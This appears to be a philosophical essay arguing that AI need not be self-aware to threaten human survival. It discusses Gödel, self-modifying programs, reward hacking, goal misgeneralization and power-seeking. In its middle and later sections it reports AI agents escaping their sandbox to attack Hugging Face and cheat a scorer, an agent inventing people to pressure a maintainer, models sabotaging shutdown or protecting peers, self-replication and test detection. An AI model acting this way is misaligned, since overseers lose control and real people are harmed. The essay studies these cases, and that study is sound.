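Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that statements about formulas became statements about numbers, which a system of arithmetic can express. Take a consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G for which F proves

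G ↔ "F does not prove G".

Suppose F proved G. Any proof in F can be checked line by line within F, so F would also prove the statement "F proves G". But F could derive "F does not prove G" from G, so it would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G.

Zhao mistakes a limit on what F can *prove* for a limit on what a machine can *construct*. An ordinary program can construct G by following Gödel's recipe, which takes a formula with a blank and fills the blank with a number calculated from that formula. The same recipe works for any suitable set of axioms.

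F proves some statements about itself. One of its theorems, once decoded, is "F proves that 1 + 1 = 2". A program that prints F's theorems will eventually print that one, without anybody forcing F to refer to itself.

A defender of Zhao could object that only a person who knows the code can read the theorem as a statement about F. That's fair, but it mainly shows that a list of theorems is a poor way to tell whether a system can reflect. A more useful test is whether a program can get information about its own rules and act on it.

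Gödel's theorem doesn't show that humans are more than machines. Some people think it does, because we can see that G is true although F can't prove it. But we can see this only if we know that F is consistent, and F itself can prove that *if* it is consistent, then G is true. Nobody has proved that human reasoning is consistent, and there is plenty of evidence that it isn't.

The theorem also doesn't restrict a machine that is allowed to make mistakes, since such a machine can accept G as a guess. Alan Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible could not be intelligent. *The Possibility of Machine Intelligence* (Deng and Zhang, 2025) reports that he excused machines' errors because even trained mathematicians make them when they try a new technique.

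### Problems that are supposed to trap a machine

Zhao gives the last decimal of pi and the liar paradox ("this sentence is a lie") as examples of "odd problems" that would trap a Turing machine.

A program that only calculates decimals will never stop. But a programmer can add a second routine that interrupts the first after an hour, or one that looks for a proof that the task never ends. Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program and input, whether the calculation will finish. This is a limit on machines, but nobody has shown that people can make that judgment in every case either.

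Another of Zhao's examples comes from Plato. To find an answer we must be able to recognize it, but if we can recognize it, it seems that we must already know it. Zhao calls this a thought trap for a Turing machine. But programs routinely avoid it, because they can have a test for the answer without having the answer. A program looking for a factor of 91 tries 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, gets a remainder each time, and then tries 7. It recognizes 7 as an answer because 91 ÷ 7 leaves no remainder.

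### Programs that read and rewrite their own code

Most computers store their programs in the same kind of memory as their data. An instruction can therefore change another instruction just as it would change a number. Suppose the total starts at 0 and the computer's memory contains this program:

1. Add 1 to the total.
2. Double the number in line 1.
3. Go back to line 1.

After three rounds the total is 7, and line 1 has become "Add 8 to the total." The program has changed one of its own rules, with no person involved after the start.

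Getting hold of the *whole* of one's own code looks harder, because a program that contained a complete copy of itself would also have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as data. Here is an English version:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

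Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the instruction itself, quotation included.

In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which implies that a program can carry out any computable task on its own code. If *t*(*p*, *x*) is a computable task that takes the text of a program *p* and some input *x*, then there is a program *e* that, given *x*, does exactly *t*(*e*, *x*). A programmer can therefore write "get my own code" as a step in any program, and there is a mechanical way to make that step work. The program can then measure its code, copy it, or run an altered version.

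Zhang Jiang's lecture slides *层级与自指* ("Levels and Self-Reference") define self-reference as feedback that crosses levels. This describes the doubling program well, since line 2 handles a rule as if it were a number. The slides also include an inequality whose graph, at the right spot, is a picture of the inequality itself. That example fits Zhao's argument better, because the spot is given by an enormous number in which a person has encoded the picture. Kleene's method doesn't require a person to do this encoding for each program.

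None of these programs reflects on its own rules in any interesting way. But a delivery company's planning program could read its own code, write several new versions of its search method, test them on last month's deliveries and replace the old method with the fastest. It would then have evaluated and changed some of its own rules, though not its aim of saving time.

If rewriting its own rules counts as reflective self-consciousness, a Turing machine can have it, and Zhao's argument from Gödel fails. Otherwise, a machine without self-awareness can rewrite its own rules, so it isn't confined to the ones it was given. Someone defending the claim that AI must be self-aware to threaten human survival may prefer the first answer, because the claim could still be true. But self-awareness would then be much easier to build than Zhao thinks, and could arrive as an ordinary software improvement.

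### The rule at the bottom

The fairest defence of Zhao is that something always stays fixed. The doubling program changes line 1 but not line 2. Another instruction could change line 2, but then that instruction would be fixed. Whatever the instructions are, the processor fetches them and carries them out in the same way. In Turing's mathematical model, the machine's table of instructions never changes during a run.

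The same thing happens in logic. A program could derive theorems from F, construct G, add it as a new axiom and repeat the process indefinitely with each stronger system. But the program is itself a fixed procedure, so as long as its axioms remain consistent, there is a Gödel sentence it never proves, however many axioms it adds.

Zhao is right about the lowest level, but the rule at that level excludes very little. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which has one fixed table and can do the work of any other Turing machine if given a description of it. The table is the same whether the machine is adding up a shopping bill or designing a weapon. Similarly, we can infer almost nothing about which plans a computer will carry out from the fact that its processor will always fetch the next instruction.

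In Turing's early design for a trainable network, which Deng and Zhang describe, every unit follows the same fixed rule. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The connections between units have switches, which outside interference can set so that the network behaves as if someone had organized it for a definite purpose. With enough units, the network can become a universal machine with a given amount of storage. Nearly everything we would want to know about its behaviour depends on how the switches are set, not on the rule.

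Brains may also have a fixed lowest level. Brain cells obey laws of physics and chemistry that nobody chose or can revise, and learning changes the connections between cells according to those laws. Yet people can examine their principles and give some up. If a fixed lowest level ruled out reflection, people couldn't reflect either. Zhao could reply that brains do something no Turing machine can do. Perhaps they do, but he would need evidence for that, and Gödel's theorem doesn't supply it.

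Ada Lovelace held an older version of Zhao's view. In the 1840s she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. According to Deng and Zhang, Turing answered by comparing a machine with a pupil who learns a great deal from a teacher and then adds much more by his own work. He thought a machine needed both "discipline", the ability to follow a procedure exactly, and "initiative", which he hoped to produce through training with rewards and punishments. He considered a machine grown up when a few general principles were enough to guide it, without detailed instructions for every case.

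Turing also suggested why people resist this. Once they see cause and effect working itself out in a brain, he said, they regard it as unimaginative drudgery rather than thinking. Zhao's remark that a Turing machine's answers would be "mere computation" may partly reflect this habit. If "thinking" means whatever we can't explain, a machine whose workings we understand will never think, but this definition doesn't limit what the machine can do.

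### Whether AI can invent rules

Zhao's claims about what AI can do are easier to check. In 2021 he wrote that current AI couldn't invent new rules and therefore wasn't creative. He still expected AI to answer most professional-level scientific questions in the near future, and believed it would one day answer questions like the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem connected with prime numbers. But he added that humans had already done some of the thinking on these questions, and that a machine would be stuck when a problem went beyond its programming.

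A benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this. It puts a system in small game-like worlds without explaining their rules, which the system has to work out by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness with features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, but the lower figure is the one to use when comparing models.

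He attributes the success of the Go program AlphaGo to Go being a closed world. A better test of his claim is to put a system in an unfamiliar world without explaining the rules, so that it has to work them out by acting and observing the results. A system that succeeds there isn't helpless when it hasn't been told the rules.

Success would be weaker evidence that AI can invent rules, because the system only has to discover the ones the world's designer put there. It also wouldn't show that the system can change its own rules. But discovery matters more than invention for the optimizer account, because a machine that can find out how an unfamiliar environment works may find dangerous options that its makers never listed.

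The world has to be unfamiliar because a system may score well only because its training was very broad. VanRullen wrote in 2025 that AI systems had improved rapidly on most benchmarks but still generalized poorly outside their training. In his view, training had grown to include so many tasks that the benchmarks tended to resemble what the systems had already practised. This fits Zhao's picture of machines that stay within what people gave them, but VanRullen was judging the systems of that time, not what a Turing machine could ever do.

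Open mathematics problems can test Zhao's claim about going beyond human thinking, because a system that solves one has found an answer that no human had supplied. Most mathematics benchmarks use problems whose answers are already known, so they can't test it. A claimed solution should count only after someone has verified it. Even when a computer has checked every step of a proof, a person has to check that the formal statement means what the author claims.

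Zhao could still point out that people posed these problems and had thought about them, but the same is true of most of what human mathematicians work on, and few would say that a mathematician who settles someone else's conjecture has created nothing.

A defender of Zhao could also say that any system that passed such tests must be reflectively self-conscious. But if the system ran on an ordinary computer, the defender would be giving up the argument from Gödel to keep the claim that self-awareness is necessary.

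### Consciousness as a condition of high intelligence

Someone could still hold that the most advanced capabilities depend on consciousness without appealing to Gödel. In *人工意识* ("Artificial Consciousness"), Lin Zuoquan (2025) raises the idea that because human intelligence includes consciousness, a machine with comparable intelligence should, loosely speaking, have comparable consciousness too. This is a natural guess, but it generalizes from one kind of intelligent being, which also has traits, such as digestion, that we don't expect in an intelligent machine.

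VanRullen's conjecture of conscious supremacy is a more definite version of this idea. It holds that some advanced capabilities depend on conscious experience. Researchers have linked consciousness with forming concepts, reasoning slowly and deliberately, monitoring one's own thinking, and connecting words to perception and action, all of which could be useful to an advanced AI.

The important step in VanRullen's argument is that the highest intelligence would require the algorithms needed for consciousness. Making today's models larger would then stop working at some point, and so would training them directly on the missing abilities. To get further, companies would have to build in the algorithms of consciousness, whether or not they realized it. VanRullen assumes that the right algorithm could make a computer conscious, which some theories deny.

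To test the conjecture, researchers would first have to say which abilities depend on consciousness, before seeing which ones AI systems master. One candidate algorithm comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to the parts responsible for perception, memory, action and language. Suppose ordinary models stopped improving on the chosen abilities despite more data, more computing power and direct training, then improved again when researchers added a global workspace but not when they added something else of equal size. If several laboratories found this, it would be good evidence that the algorithm was necessary.

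It wouldn't yet be evidence that *experience* was necessary. For that, we would also need a reason to think that the algorithm produces experience, and the theories of consciousness disagree about this. (VanRullen notes that several teams have already built workspace-like features into AI systems to improve performance.)

A slowdown alone would be weak evidence, because it could have other causes. VanRullen thinks reaching human-level AI may take learning methods that generalize better, or training on every conceivable task, and neither obviously requires consciousness. If an ordinary model mastered one of the chosen abilities, that would count against the conjecture. A believer in conscious supremacy could answer that the model had become conscious by accident, as VanRullen's scenario allows, but giving that answer every time a system succeeds would make the conjecture impossible to test.

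A limit on unconscious systems would also have to stop them before they could threaten human survival. VanRullen thinks extinction becomes a risk somewhere between human-level AI and superintelligence. If an unconscious system could reach that level and stall only beyond it, conscious supremacy would hold for the highest levels of intelligence, but the necessity claim would still be false.

Suppose, however, that the wall is low enough. Write K for "it is capable enough to threaten human survival", E for "it has experiences" and T for "it threatens human survival". Then:

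- If T, then K.
- If K, then E.
- Therefore, if T, then E.

This is the necessity claim for phenomenal consciousness, and the argument is valid. On this argument, an unconscious machine would be too weak to be dangerous, even if its goal gave no weight to human survival. One could argue similarly for reflective self-consciousness by claiming that no machine can become dangerously capable unless it can examine and revise its own methods.

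Zhao's position allows for powerful unconscious machines. If engineers built one powerful enough to end humanity, a believer in conscious supremacy would have to admit a mistake, but Zhao would say that people could still control it.

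## Whether humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness

The claim that AI must be self-aware to threaten human survival depends on the premise that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, by which Zhao means reflective self-consciousness. His argument from Gödel doesn't support this premise, and the past machines he cites were mostly too limited to escape human control. Recent AI systems are a better test because they can act in many places and nobody wrote their behaviour line by line.

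In the ordinary sense, people control a machine if it does only what they have permitted, or if they can stop it in time when it does something else. Control in this sense can fail without anyone dying, so we can get evidence about it before a catastrophe. If controlling a machine instead meant keeping it from threatening human survival, the premise that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness would just restate the claim that AI must be self-aware to threaten human survival, and couldn't support it.

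### Written rules and trained behaviour

The premise is plausible for a machine whose rules were all written by hand. A lift that serves four floors can be at any of them, with its doors open or shut and the call button on each floor lit or unlit, so it has 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 states. An engineer can check in every state that the lift doesn't move with its doors open. If it does, she can find the faulty rule and rewrite it. A stronger motor wouldn't make the rules harder to check, so for lifts Zhao is right that more power needn't mean less control.

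Nobody could check every state of a large program like this, but its rules are still there to read when something goes wrong. A neural network is different. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, θ, and training searches for a θ that makes this quantity high:

average of R(*s*, what the network does in *s*) over the training situations *s*

Designers choose the reward R and the training situations. A program then makes a huge number of small adjustments to θ, each in whichever direction seems to raise the average reward. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour, and an engineer who reads the numbers in θ won't find a rule for when the doors may open.

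Even if the training works perfectly, the network may not behave as its designers intended. The reward function R may reward something other than what they want. Even if R is right, two networks that earn the same reward in every training situation may behave differently in a new one, and their average reward gives no reason to prefer either.

### A high score for the wrong thing

In 2016, OpenAI published a well-known example of a faulty reward. It had trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the route. The agent learned to circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared, and it never finished the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses this example to illustrate reward hacking, or getting a reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

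OpenAI has since found much more elaborate cases of cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original and copied it. The training rewarded the copy. According to OpenAI's technical report, this reinforced the behaviour, and similar cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the company's most serious incident.

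OpenAI also says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, which partly supports the control premise. But people can patch only the hacks they notice. They also have to decide what counts as cheating, which OpenAI admits is difficult because designers sometimes want a clever shortcut.

### A goal that fits only in training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, gives a clear example of the other problem. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded it for doing so. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same reward.

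| Rule the agent might learn | Coin at the end (training) | Coin elsewhere (test) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get the coin | succeeds | succeeds |
| Run to the end | succeeds | may run past the coin |

When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. It was still as capable as before, but the goal it had learned matched the intended one only in training.

OpenAI suspects that something similar happened in 2026. It trains some agents to divide up a task and communicate through a messaging tool. Other agents, which were supposed to work alone and had no such tool, found their own ways to exchange messages. OpenAI believes this began as a generalization from the teamwork training. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI proposed it after the event. A proper test would compare these agents with others trained the same way except for the teamwork.

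Few people would say that the boat agent or the CoinRun agent reflected on its rules. Both still did something their designers hadn't wanted, although this did no harm in a video game.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, similar failures caused some harm outside the laboratory. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular security flaw to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. Some got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

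The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. It reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

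The purpose seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check their methods. ("Concluded" describes their written reasoning and what they did next, and implies nothing about experience.) They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

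The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found reasoning in which agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their attempts to hide the cheating were aimed at the scorer.

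These findings are somewhat uncertain. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts to review, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them and say that these readers made mistakes. Their remit also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents they were investigating would have done something worse in other circumstances.

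The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's account, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. The attack had already weakened by then because a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, so the end of the attack can't be attributed entirely to human control.

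OpenAI was slower. Its agents left their first unauthorized message on 12 May, during training, and a team there noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI received the decisive alert on 19 July and connected its agents with the break-in the next day, 69 days after the first message. It then stopped the evaluation, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

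### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

A second incident came to light that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs total. It allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure the most the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

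The percentages are rough, and the 19 actions weren't independent. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get harmful code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

An agent given a puzzle to solve tried deceiving people as one way to solve it, though nobody had told it to. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior". The name fits because a genie in a story may grant a wish exactly as worded but in a way that horrifies the person who made it.

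AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it treated them as part of a fictional test. If it took everything for a simulation, the incident is weaker evidence of what it would do to people it recognized as real, but it would still have sent the messages to real people.

### How much the incidents count against the premise

Nobody has shown that any of these systems is conscious or can examine and revise its own final goals. If they lack self-awareness, then machines without it have gone well beyond what people permitted. That refutes the premise that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, if "control" means always keeping the machine within its permitted limits.

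Zhao could appeal to the other part of the ordinary meaning and say that people can always stop such a machine before it does irreparable harm. People did stop these agents. Noticing and stopping them took up to three days at AISI, and several weeks at OpenAI if we count from the first message. But nothing suggests that the agents could have ended humanity however long they had, so the incidents don't show a danger to human survival or a lasting loss of control.

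They also don't show that people would stop a more powerful machine in time. H could become much shorter as machines become more capable. Better monitoring, which AISI and OpenAI are working on, could shorten D as well. But Zhao's premise covers machines of any power, so D would have to stay below H however short H became. This is Wiener's worry about the machine that acts faster than its owner can understand it. Self-awareness might change either number, for example by helping a machine to hide, but a machine can be fast without being self-aware.

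Another possible defence of the premise is that the agents were self-aware. Some of them set their assigned tasks aside to help the group, and one wrote that its work had diverged from the original challenge. This is a change of aim, but it isn't evidence that an agent examined its old goal and judged it not worth having. OpenAI attributes much of the change to messages from other agents, which the agents didn't consistently distrust. Anyone who calls this reflective self-consciousness can keep the premise despite the incidents, but must then accept that ordinary training has already produced self-aware machines unintentionally. In that case, the premise is no reassurance about the systems that companies are building.

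### Blaming the people who set up the tests

There is a lot of evidence that human mistakes caused these incidents. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that they needed this instruction.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model at OpenAI had ever solved 198 (22%) of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In later experiments, it also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions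 and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

So the conditions mattered a great deal, but they don't explain everything. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. And a hundredfold reduction may not be enough if people use the systems much more. If the rate fell from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 10,000 while the number of runs grew from a thousand to a million, the expected number of break-ins would rise from 10 to 100. (These are invented figures, chosen to show the effect of scale.)

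More importantly, this reply is about blame, as Samuel's complaint about Wiener's followers was, while the control premise is about what will happen. To deny the danger, a defender would also have to claim that people will stop making such mistakes, or that their mistakes will always be small. OpenAI admitted, according to Axios, that in hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". People commonly lose control of things by missing signals, so this failure counts against the premise.

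### Yuan's view that the danger lies in society

Yuan argues more systematically that the problem lies in people. He uses historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society produces what it needs shapes its laws, politics and ideas. On this view, humans are human because of practice, which for Marxists means deliberately changing the world. Yuan argues that practice takes purpose, creativity and awareness of what one is doing, and that AI has none of these because it only carries out instructions and algorithms that people gave it. He calls AI "machine 2.0" and concludes that it could never rule or destroy humanity by itself.

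He therefore thinks the risks depend on who owns AI. He expects mass unemployment, greater inequality and AI weapons under capitalism. He thinks some risks would remain under socialism, but that they would be small, controllable and no threat to human survival.

The first part of this argument has the same weakness as Searle's. A machine with no purpose in the full sense can still do things that nobody wants. Yuan also wrote in 2021 that people set the limits of what AI can do, and that a learning system can do nothing outside its particular setting until someone adds a new algorithm. That was a reasonable description of a Go program, but it doesn't fit agents that went from a security test to an attack on another company without anyone adding anything.

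The second part is more promising. Companies competing for profit have a reason to build powerful systems quickly and spend less on monitoring them, and a different form of ownership might make people more careful. But AISI is a public body that doesn't sell AI, and it had an incident too. Yuan could correctly reply that private companies built the models AISI was testing. However, changing who owns a system doesn't ensure that its score matches the aim behind it. If a ministry ran Wiener's bottle factory and judged it by the number of bottles it made, the factory could still use up the town's water.

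Yuan therefore mainly shifts the blame from the machine to the society that uses it. His theory would rule out the danger only if socialism reliably prevented mistakes in training and testing, and he gives no argument that it does.

### Misuse

Yuan is right that a machine can be dangerous because of how people use it, and in that case the control premise may be true. An AI that helps a murderous group design a pathogen needs no self-awareness and doesn't seek power, but it is dangerous because people control it.

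In Zhao's argument, this is a problem for the step from "humans can control it" to "it doesn't threaten human survival". The step holds only if the people in control want humanity to survive and don't destroy it by accident while fighting each other. Yuan himself grants that AI weapons, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, could bring humanity to the point of destroying itself.

Misuse falls outside the narrower necessity claim, but a government still couldn't treat a machine as safe merely because it always obeyed.

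### Gradual loss of influence

People might also lose control even if no one misuses a machine and no machine seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over more of these roles, these systems depend less on people, and people become less able to make them serve human interests.

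For example, if a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers, a general strike that halves those taxes costs it 40% of its income. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and workers supply only 10%, the same strike costs it 5%. The workers still have the right to strike, but the government has much less reason to listen to them.

Losses in one area can also lead to losses in another. People with less economic power have less influence over politics, which makes it harder for them to pass laws protecting their economic position. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if AI improved only gradually and no systems conspired to take over. This argument about how societies work is hard to test in advance. Voters might see the problem coming and keep important roles for people.

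A permanent loss of influence threatens human survival only if something further happens, such as the economy using up resources that people need to live. But the possibility of such a loss shows that the premise "humans can control any machine" is ambiguous. It may mean that people could switch off any single machine, which doesn't imply that they could switch off all of them together. A city might be able to do without any one of the systems that run its farms, power stations and hospitals, and still be unable to feed itself if it turned them all off.

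## How much a power-seeking system must know about itself

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on information about their own situation, such as how they expected their test to be scored. If having such information makes a system self-aware, the optimizer account already relies on self-awareness under another name. Someone who believes that AI must be self-aware to threaten human survival could then accept most of that account without giving up that belief.

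### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of system he thinks people should worry about. It has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
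- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and the real world.

Carlsmith argues that companies will have strong reasons to build such systems, that some may seek power in ways nobody intended, and that this could permanently disempower humanity. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. (Disempowerment needn't mean extinction, but a machine that caused extinction against human resistance would presumably need similar abilities.)

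None of the three properties requires experience. Carlsmith asks only that a system do something "close enough" to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans, a test much like Dennett's intentional stance. He grants that planning and strategic awareness might go together with whatever makes a being deserve moral concern. But he mentions this as a reason some developers might avoid building such systems, and his argument for the danger doesn't use it.

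The properties don't require reflective self-consciousness either, since Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that the system can modify itself.

A power-seeking system needs a model of itself because it needs strategic awareness. Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether the system could answer questions about its own prospects as well as people can, such as what would happen if it resisted being switched off or got more computing power. The system must also use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo fails because it plans with a model that covers only the Go board. A language model that answered every such question perfectly but never used the answers to decide what to do would also fail.

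Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses strategic awareness alongside situational awareness. The two are easy to confuse, but a system could have either without the other. It could know what would happen if someone cut its power without knowing whether it was being tested. Another system might recognize a test by the style of the questions but know nothing about its power supply.

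### Whether the system needs the word "I"

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He knew from the start that some shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he realized that he was that shopper.

Much of what a power-seeking system needs to know is like what Perry knew before he realized this. Suppose the library system's model includes the fact that the catalogue won't get finished unless server 12 keeps running. The system then has a reason to protect server 12, just as it has a reason to protect the card index, even if its model doesn't include the fact that server 12 is the machine doing the planning.

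Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* groups together cases in which language models protected *other* models from shutdown, for example by inflating their scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. A model's concern for its own survival can't be the only cause of this behaviour.

### Gathering resources

A planner can gather resources while knowing almost nothing about itself. The AI in Wiener's bottle factory could take all the water in the river using a model of only the water, the bottles and the valves it could open.

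Computing power is an exception, because a system has a reason to get more of it for its own use only if its model of the world links its calculations to the computers they run on. Even this is a modest piece of self-knowledge, comparable to knowing that a van needs fuel to make deliveries.

### Avoiding shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. After the third, the models saw a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Palisade had asked them to allow this. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini still sabotaged the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI never did. When Palisade left out the request to allow shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 79 runs,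 Gemini in 9 and Claude in 3, according to Futurism.

These numbers may reflect a wish to survive, but they may also reflect conflicting instructions. The models were told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to separate the two explanations by running several versions of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each.

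| What the researchers changed | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No advance request to allow shutdown | 7% |
| Advance request to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

The other 93% of runs in the first row weren't all sabotage. The researchers counted a run as a failure to comply if the model did anything except immediately ask for the next problem, including trying to hand in the answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

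With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions didn't completely remove the resistance. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's own.

Neither the threat of replacement nor a shutdown after the task made a difference, though both should have if the models wanted above all to survive. This is evidence against survival being a powerful final goal in these models, but they may still have a weak preference for it. Even 1,000 compliant runs in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing such a streak (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05).

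One commenter on the post objected that this misses the reason for worrying about shutdown. The commenter argued that a model that resists because it can't finish its task when it is off is following exactly the logic of instrumental convergence, and that an explicit instruction only outweighs that logic. One of the investigators replied that the model's motive came from one task in one situation, and that the test gave no sign that training had given the model a general tendency toward self-preservation.

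The commenter is right that an instrumental motive doesn't require a survival instinct. The off-switch calculation also predicts the last row of the table, because a shutdown can't interfere with a task that is already finished. But a model that was only trying to follow its instructions would produce the same row, so the experiment can't show how strongly a model would pursue a goal without instructions about shutdown.

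On either explanation, the model needs to connect the shutdown with the unfinished task. It doesn't need to care about itself, or even to represent the machine being shut down as itself.

The results also call for caution because Gemini may not have taken the shutdown to be real. In the version with an advance request, it did not comply immediately in 160 runs, and in 89% of those its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model's response to a shutdown it treats as a puzzle is little evidence of what it would do if it took the shutdown to be real.

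### Copying itself

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves and got the copies running. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. The researchers had told the models to do it and given them the tools, and the models' files were already on the machine. The study showed that the models could carry out the steps, but not that they would choose to.

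Copying files on one machine is also much easier than surviving on the open internet. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in April 2025, divides replication into stages such as obtaining computing power, acquiring the model's files and keeping the copy running. The best models completed many of the separate tasks, but AISI judged that they weren't yet a credible threat, partly because they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither study is a good guide to what they can do in late 2026.

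A system can copy itself with very little self-knowledge. Computer worms have done so since the 1980s, and they need only a routine that finds their own code. A system that copies itself *in order to* achieve a goal must also represent that the copy could keep running if the original stopped, and would work towards the same goal. It therefore needs some information about its own goal, but it doesn't have to evaluate whether that goal is good.

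### Behaving differently when tested

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. The software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Nobody would call the cars self-aware, because they were following a detection rule written by people who wanted to cheat.

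To choose such behaviour as a means to its own goal, a system would need to represent that it was probably being tested at that moment, and that what the testers saw would affect what they did to it. This does require something like Perry's realization that he was the shopper, because the system has to place itself in one of the tests, not just know that people test AI systems.

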